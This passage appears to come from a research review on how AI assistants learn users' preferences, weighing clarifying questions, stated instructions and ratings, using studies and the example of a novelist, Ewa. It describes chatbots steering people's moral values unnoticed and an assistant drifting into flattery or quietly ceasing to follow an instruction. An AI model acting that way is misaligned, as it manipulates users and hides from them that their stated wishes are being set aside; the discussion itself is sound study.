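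Later methods also teach models when to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) simulates conversations with users, scores each question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model to ask only when necessary. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward both the timing and the content of questions, and reports more successful tasks with shorter conversations. These rewards work best when a task has a correct outcome to check. Someone's values have no such outcome, so the developer needs a simulated person or an ideal response instead. Training can also go wrong, as it did for the reinforcement learning model in Bose and colleagues' comparison.

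### Accepting an answer after being asked

People like assistants that ask clarifying questions, but they may then check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but let participants choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

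For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the three preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each failed one. For example, a faulty recommendation might be for a lock that participants could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which were on the screen.

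| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |

As intended, the clarifying questions reduced the number of people who had to ask for something that suited them better. Participants also felt better understood and more satisfied. But they accepted more of both the correct and the faulty recommendations. The difference in acceptance between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were about as good at telling them apart but less demanding.

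The location of the mistake also mattered. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned the other part, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions. Participants also named the mistake less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%). Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with that part.

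But the participants who were asked questions also got recommendations that fitted them better, because the recommendations followed their answers, whereas participants who weren't asked got random options. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. A third group could help separate the two if the assistant already had their preferences and followed them without asking.

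An assistant should be careful about what it learns from an accepted recommendation. Someone who accepts the lock with a two-week delivery may still care about the deadline and not have noticed the conflict. Participants left the faulty part unchanged 92% of the time when they later said they hadn't noticed the mistake, compared with 24% when they said they had. An assistant that treated their acceptance as a revealed preference would learn to ignore a requirement they had stated and still held. Satisfaction ratings would not expose the error, since people were more satisfied after the questions.

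The stakes were low, and nobody had to live with the lock they chose. People might check more carefully if they were spending their own money, although those who believe an assistant has understood them may still see less reason to check.

### Questions built into what the assistant makes

A question in a chat window works badly for things people find hard to put into words, such as how a page should look. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied software that builds a custom interface for a request and puts the questions inside it. The software might show a rough sketch first, leave a slot empty for the person to fill, or offer a calendar as an alternative to a list it has drawn.

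Twelve people used it for three tasks each, in learning, writing and planning. They saw 330 such prompts and responded to 139. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether their preferences had already been on their minds, and participants said that 63% of the preferences had come from seeing the prompt. They could hardly have included these in a description written beforehand.

Some of these preferences may not last. In 79% of the cases where people expressed a preference through a prompt, they picked one of the options on offer, so what they expressed depended heavily on which options the software gave them. People chose the same kind of layout from one task to the next no more often than chance would predict, though the study had only six comparable pairs of choices. Their attitude to being asked was more consistent, as those who welcomed questions in the first two sessions tended to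 welcome them in the third.

Three of the participants then used the software for several more days. For at least two of them, their own early sessions helped predict how they would feel about later questions. Those sessions were of little use for predicting whether participants would respond. In the first study, people rated the prompts they ignored almost as useful as the ones they used (3.92 and 4.02 out of 5). Sometimes an alternative they ignored had confirmed that they preferred what was already there. A system that treated silence as a sign of an unwanted question would therefore often be wrong.

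Kim and colleagues didn't compare their software with a version that asked nothing, so they can't say whether asking questions led to better interfaces. They show that people form preferences when prompted, which could be an advantage of asking or a problem with it.

### Do the questions change the answers?

An assistant that asks whether it is right to steal bread for a starving child also reminds the person of starving children. If such questions change people's preferences to fit the questions, this could explain some of the apparent success of conversational elicitation.

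In GATE, Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had shifted people's judgements. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering the questions with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were similar, and they concluded that the questions hadn't done so.

This check can miss many changes in individual people's answers. If the questions moved five people from no to yes and five others from yes to no, the share of yes answers would stay the same. These individual changes are what matter for learning one person's values, but Li and colleagues couldn't look for them because nobody judged the test cases before the questions.

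The groups were also small. In moral reasoning, 30 people wrote descriptions and 91 answered questions of some kind. For a case that divides people evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 21 percentage points. Writing a description for five minutes may also shift people's views, in which case both groups' views would have changed and comparing them would not reveal it.

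People can accept a mistaken account of their own preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they hadn't chosen, an effect called choice blindness. An assistant may likewise sum up a conversation incorrectly, and the person may agree with the summary and even supply reasons for it. Tomasz may have done something similar when he accepted the assistant's distinction between the shop and his family.

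Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for a shift in people's values after an ordinary, well-meant conversation. They asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire after each piece of advice. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text about it by the same models.

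After the conversation, people's answers moved towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points, based on a six-point rating scale. That is about 0.4 to 0.5 times the typical difference between people, enough to move an average person to roughly the 65th to 70th percentile. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

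GATE's check could easily have missed a shift of this size. On a question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would change the share of yes answers by about 16 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for a single case. But Rahman and colleagues' models were helping people write advice rather than asking about their values, so a conversation like GATE's could have a smaller or different effect.

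A chatbot that tries to persuade can cause longer-lasting changes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used moral scenarios that people had rated as moderately wrong, so judgements could move either way. Rahman and colleagues report that five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, so people may not be able to tell when a conversation is steering them.

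Surveys and written descriptions can also influence the values people report. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which just asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported. In a conversation, unlike a survey or written description, the system chooses which considerations to raise with each person. If it records someone's values straight after the conversation, it may store a temporary shift as a lasting preference. Asking again a few days later, without showing the earlier answers, would help distinguish the two.

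Some researchers want the conversation to change people's answers. In work on reflective dialogue, Blair and colleagues (2025) use a language model to help people work out their preferences while they criticise an AI agent's behaviour. Someone who has never thought about a question may give a better answer after ten minutes of discussion, and a system that avoided any influence would get only their first thought.

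An experiment could help distinguish this kind of reflection from steering by varying the opening case. Half the participants might first hear about the starving child and half about the closed store, with no restrictions on how the model continued. If both groups gave similar judgements a week later, the order of the questions probably didn't matter much. If their judgements still depended on which case they had heard first, the system would have recorded the effect of its opening question as part of their values.

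## When a person's words and choices conflict, which should count?

Tomasz's sister Ewa is writing a crime novel. She has told her assistant to be blunt about her drafts and to leave out compliments. She rates a response 48 when it tells her that the second chapter adds nothing and should go, and 83 when it praises the chapter's atmosphere and suggests a small cut. After a month, the assistant has a clear record of her rating praise higher than the criticism she asked for.

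A clarifying question sometimes resolves a conflict like this, as when Tomasz explained that he wanted short answers for the shop and full ones about his mother's health. But Ewa's instruction and her ratings concern the same drafts, so a difference in topic can't explain the conflict. There are at least four views about what the assistant should do.

### Four views of one conflict

Economists who follow Paul Samuelson would go by Ewa's ratings, because she gives up nothing by asking for blunt criticism, and asking makes her sound like a serious writer. Her ratings also reflect how the criticism felt, which she couldn't fully know when she wrote the instruction. Companies that rank content by engagement act on a similar view. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes their algorithms as treating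 engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

The argument for favouring choices over words works best when choosing means giving something up, as when a person accepts less pay for shorter hours. Rating a response takes Ewa no more effort than typing a sentence into a settings box, and Kirk and colleagues also call preference judgements "cheap". The argument therefore gives her 83 ratings little advantage over her instruction.

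Others would go by the instruction, because choices show lapses and biases as well as values. Milli and colleagues cite Agan and others (2023), who argue that algorithms trained on quick, impulsive behaviour will reproduce the biases of quick thinking. Ewa gives her ratings moments after reading something painful about her own work. She wrote the instruction when she was calm, perhaps because she knew how much she enjoys praise. If so, she would have expected to like the flattering responses, and her high ratings are no evidence that she has changed her mind. But statements have biases too, and she may have asked for criticism only because she thinks good writers ought to want it.

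A third view goes by what Ewa would endorse on reflection. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 argument that people have desires about their own desires, which he calls second-order desires. In one of his examples, an addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. On Frankfurt's account, the addict who gives in acts against his own will. Ewa may likewise wish she cared less for praise, in which case the assistant should stay blunt. Or she may look at her ratings, decide that encouragement keeps her writing, and give up the idea that she has to suffer for her book.

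Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have more authority than other desires. In practice, the assistant also can't observe what Ewa would endorse after ideal reflection, only what she says after a particular conversation, and its questions may have steered her answers.

On the fourth view, the conflict is a reason to ask the person about it. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out that a system may find a conflict because it has misread the person or because the person really is inconsistent, and that asking can help in both cases. Ewa may have rated the gentler responses higher because they were also more specific, or because she mistook flattery for an accurate judgement, an error that ratings can easily hide. The assistant could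 show her two responses that make the same criticisms in different tones, or describe the pattern in her ratings and ask what she makes of it.

Asking her doesn't fully avoid the choice between words and ratings, because her reply is another statement. An assistant that always follows the reply still favors her words over her ratings, though she is better informed when she replies than when she gave the original instruction. The assistant also needs a default for when she ignores the question.

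### A Twitter feed ranked by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets a feed shows people based on their behaviour with those it might show based on their stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

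The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

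Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so for political tweets their behaviour conflicted with their statements. Across all topics, however, people said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement was some guide to their stated preferences.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored about 20 tweets for each person: 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The simulated feed kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile to political opponents.

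But this improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side. Following people's stated preferences could therefore show them less of what their opponents say without reducing the attacks they see on those opponents.

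This result suggests that people's statements can share the biases found in their behaviour. Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, a feed that favours a person's own side may be bad for public debate and still match that person's values.

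The three-point scale produced many ties, which the researchers broke at random. In another version, they broke ties by favoring whatever was less hostile. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it also added a goal that the researchers, not the users, had chosen.

Nobody used the simulated feed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been happier with it or would have left. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. Twitter could search far more tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

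The stated preferences in this study also differed from Ewa's instruction, because people gave them one tweet at a time, just after reading it, much as she rates responses. The experiment therefore compares considered judgements with clicks and viewing time, and both her instruction and her ratings count as considered judgements. The experiment is a better argument against learning from how long she spends reading a compliment than against learning from her ratings.

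### When judgements miss what helps

Even if Ewa's words and ratings agreed, both could be wrong about what would improve her novel. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) compared people's judgements with an actual benefit. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words with short memory aids written by a language model. For example, an aid for "benevolent" might link it to "benefit" through a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

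The researchers had two aids for each word. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of them and the student rated it from 1 to 5. After a correct answer, the student could see both and pick the one that seemed more helpful. The app also counted how many attempts students needed to learn the word with each aid. The researchers checked how often these measures favoured the same aid.

| Measures compared | Agreement | Pairs of aids |
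|---|---|---|
| Ratings and pairwise choices | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and speed of learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Pairwise choices and speed of learning | 40.7% | 59 |

The researchers left out ties, so unrelated measures would agree about half the time. With so few pairs, neither 50.7% nor 40.7% can be distinguished from chance. An individual student's rating of an aid also had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how many attempts that student needed.

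Part of the mismatch may come from the measure of learning. A few students' attempts at one word are a noisy sign of which aid is better, and noise would pull the agreement towards 50% even if students judged the aids well. The measure also covers only short-term learning.

The researchers trained their system on all three signals because they thought a memory aid should be both effective and welcome. A student might not want to see a bizarre or offensive one, even if it worked well. Ewa's assistant could similarly track whether her drafts improve, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement. Ewa may also care more about enjoying her evenings of writing than about the finished book. Measuring results can show whether blunt criticism works, but not how much she wants it to work.

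### Choosing between two models of oneself

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built one model from each person's stated rules and another from their choices, then let the person decide between them. The researchers wanted people to adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

They worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for deciding where each donation should go. The 23 people who started included one couple who took part together. The process for each participant had three stages:

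1. They chose between two possible recipients 40–50 times. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these factors to the choices.
2. They wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen then answered another 50–100 pairs to update the model trained on their choices.
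3. They answered 50 new pairs as a test. A researcher then showed them both models without saying which was which, along with every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant.

Fifteen people completed all three stages. Lee and colleagues report that ten of them preferred the model trained on their choices and five preferred their own rules. For the 14 with test results, the models trained on choices predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the rules predicted 78%.

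These figures are weaker evidence for relying on choices than they seem. The test used pairwise choices, the same task that had trained one of the models. Many participants had also retrained that model after writing their rules, so it reflected their latest thinking, including anything they had learned from writing them. One volunteer, for instance, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing the rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, and then used the new pairs to test that principle.

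The averages also hide large differences between people. For one volunteer, the trained model was right only 56% of the time, compared with 80% for the rules. A staff member's rules favoured poor areas, but her choices gave more weight to travel time. She liked her rules as a way to push herself beyond day-to-day operations, but picked the trained model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Someone in Ewa's position might similarly decide that her instruction was an aspiration and that her ratings were the better guide.

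The director of a shelter and food pantry kept the rules he had written, even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the model trained on his choices predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he trusted the process of writing rules more than his pairwise choices. The other four who kept their rules chose them because they handled the factors better. Some trained models had learned weights that the participants rejected, such as a score that rose steadily with an organisation's size.

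The shelter director did not see better prediction as a reason to accept a model, because it predicted answers he had given case by case and didn't trust as a basis for policy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have given him the wrong model by his own standard. But the process took several sessions, most of them an hour or longer, and few people would spend that much time configuring an assistant. Participants were also deciding where other people's food should go, so they didn't have to resist an option that flattered them.

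### Comparing choices with reasons

Liscio and colleagues looked for a way to handle such conflicts in a large group. They used a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them also wrote at least one reason for their choices. The researchers wanted to rank five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, protecting nature and the landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

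One method draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that to value something is partly to treat it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. A value that drove a choice should therefore appear in the person's explanation of that choice. When the explanation and the choice suggest different values, the method relies on the explanation.

Suppose a resident gives 70 points to producing energy on a large scale in a few places and 30 to letting the market decide. The method starts with a table of which values usually go with each policy, and gives a value all the points of the policies linked to it. The table links cost-effectiveness to both policies, but landscape only to the first. This gives

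- cost-effectiveness: 70 + 30 = 100
- landscape: 70

However, the resident's only written reason is that large-scale production in a few places would protect the landscape. The method therefore treats cost as not having driven that choice and subtracts the choice's 70 points from cost-effectiveness, which falls to 30. Landscape stays at 70 and now ranks first.

To test the rankings, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as a method that used only choices.

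This is a weak test of whether reasons reveal people's values. The starting table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so the method that used only choices ranked it first for everyone, whatever they had chosen. The evaluators had also read the reasons, and may have relied on them as the combined method did. The two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. A method that used only reasons did almost as well as the combined one, so the choices added little.

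The researchers also proposed a system in which a language model would label the values in everyone's reasons. The system would then ask the people whose ranking from choices differed most from their ranking from reasons whether the model had labeled their reasons correctly. Their corrections would train the model, which should improve the rankings for everyone else too.

The researchers simulated this by using stored human labels as the answers, with 39 new people in each round. The method did no better than picking people at random. One problem is that it tended to select people who had written very little. On the researchers' measure, two opposite rankings of five values are 20 points apart. If a person's reasons mention none of the values, all five are tied, and that ranking is 10 points from any ranking without ties. The average participant's two rankings were only 8 points apart, so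 a person who wrote little could look more inconsistent than average without contradicting themselves.

The simulation doesn't show whether live questioning would help, because no participant had a chance to explain or reconsider. Its only question was whether the system had read the reasons correctly. If Ewa's assistant asked her that question, she would confirm that she wants blunt criticism, but the assistant would still have to decide what to do about her ratings. Liscio and colleagues suggest that, once the system has confirmed a conflict is real, it could help the person reflect and let them change their choices or give further reasons, but the researchers didn't test this.

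### What people accept

People may object to how a system learns about them even when what it learns is correct. After the PRISM-X conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 participants about six ways of personalising an AI. Two of these, which the researchers call active, use written instructions or ratings of responses. The other four are passive and use demographics, past conversations, psychological characteristics such as mood, or physical reactions recorded by a camera. Participants scored how useful each method would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it.

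Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100 and passive ones 52.5. Psychological characteristics and physical reactions were the least acceptable. Past conversations came in between because people thought using them would be helpful but would reduce their own control.

Ewa's instruction and her ratings both count as active, so this result doesn't favour one over the other. It does suggest she would mind more if the assistant drew conclusions from her mood or facial expressions.

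The scores also don't measure how accurately each method describes people. Participants judged short descriptions of the methods, and a person can be comfortable writing instructions that describe them badly. A camera might detect every wince at a harsh comment and still be unwelcome. In the same experiment, the model that had a description of the user in its instructions did worst, although written instructions were among the most acceptable methods. Some of those descriptions contained only demographics, so this wasn't a direct test of instructions. Participants had also just spent much of an hour rating responses, which may have made that method seem more normal.

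Whether a person finds a method acceptable still matters, because they can reasonably refuse one that works. It also affects the evidence a system gets, since people who dislike being watched may change their behaviour or stop using the assistant.

### Is it paternalistic to favour words?

If Ewa keeps rewarding praise and her assistant keeps criticising her, the assistant may seem to treat her like a child who can't be trusted to know what she likes. This is a serious objection, because developers who discount choices as "biased" can discount any choice they disapprove of, and many people are tired of software meant to improve them. If her instruction is old, or she wrote it only to complete a form, holding her to it could also enforce a wish she no longer has.

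But an assistant that follows Ewa's ratings also overrules her. It sets aside her explicit instruction because it has concluded from her behaviour that she didn't mean it, and it favours how she feels just after reading a comment over what she planned when she was calm. Paternalism usually means overriding someone's wishes for their own good, but if Ewa asked for bluntness because she knew that praise would tempt her, an assistant that stays blunt is carrying out her plan.

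Choices also depend on what a developer shows people. Milli and colleagues note that users are more inclined to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over time a ranking algorithm influences even which accounts people choose to follow. A company that claims only to give people what they choose has already influenced their options. It may also earn more when people stay longer, so it has an interest in treating their behaviour as their real preference.

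So neither rule is neutral, but Ewa can more easily correct an assistant that follows her words. She can read her instruction and delete it when she gets tired of blunt criticism. If the assistant learns from her ratings that she prefers praise and doesn't tell her, she may never find out that it stopped following the instruction, and may conclude that her drafts have improved.
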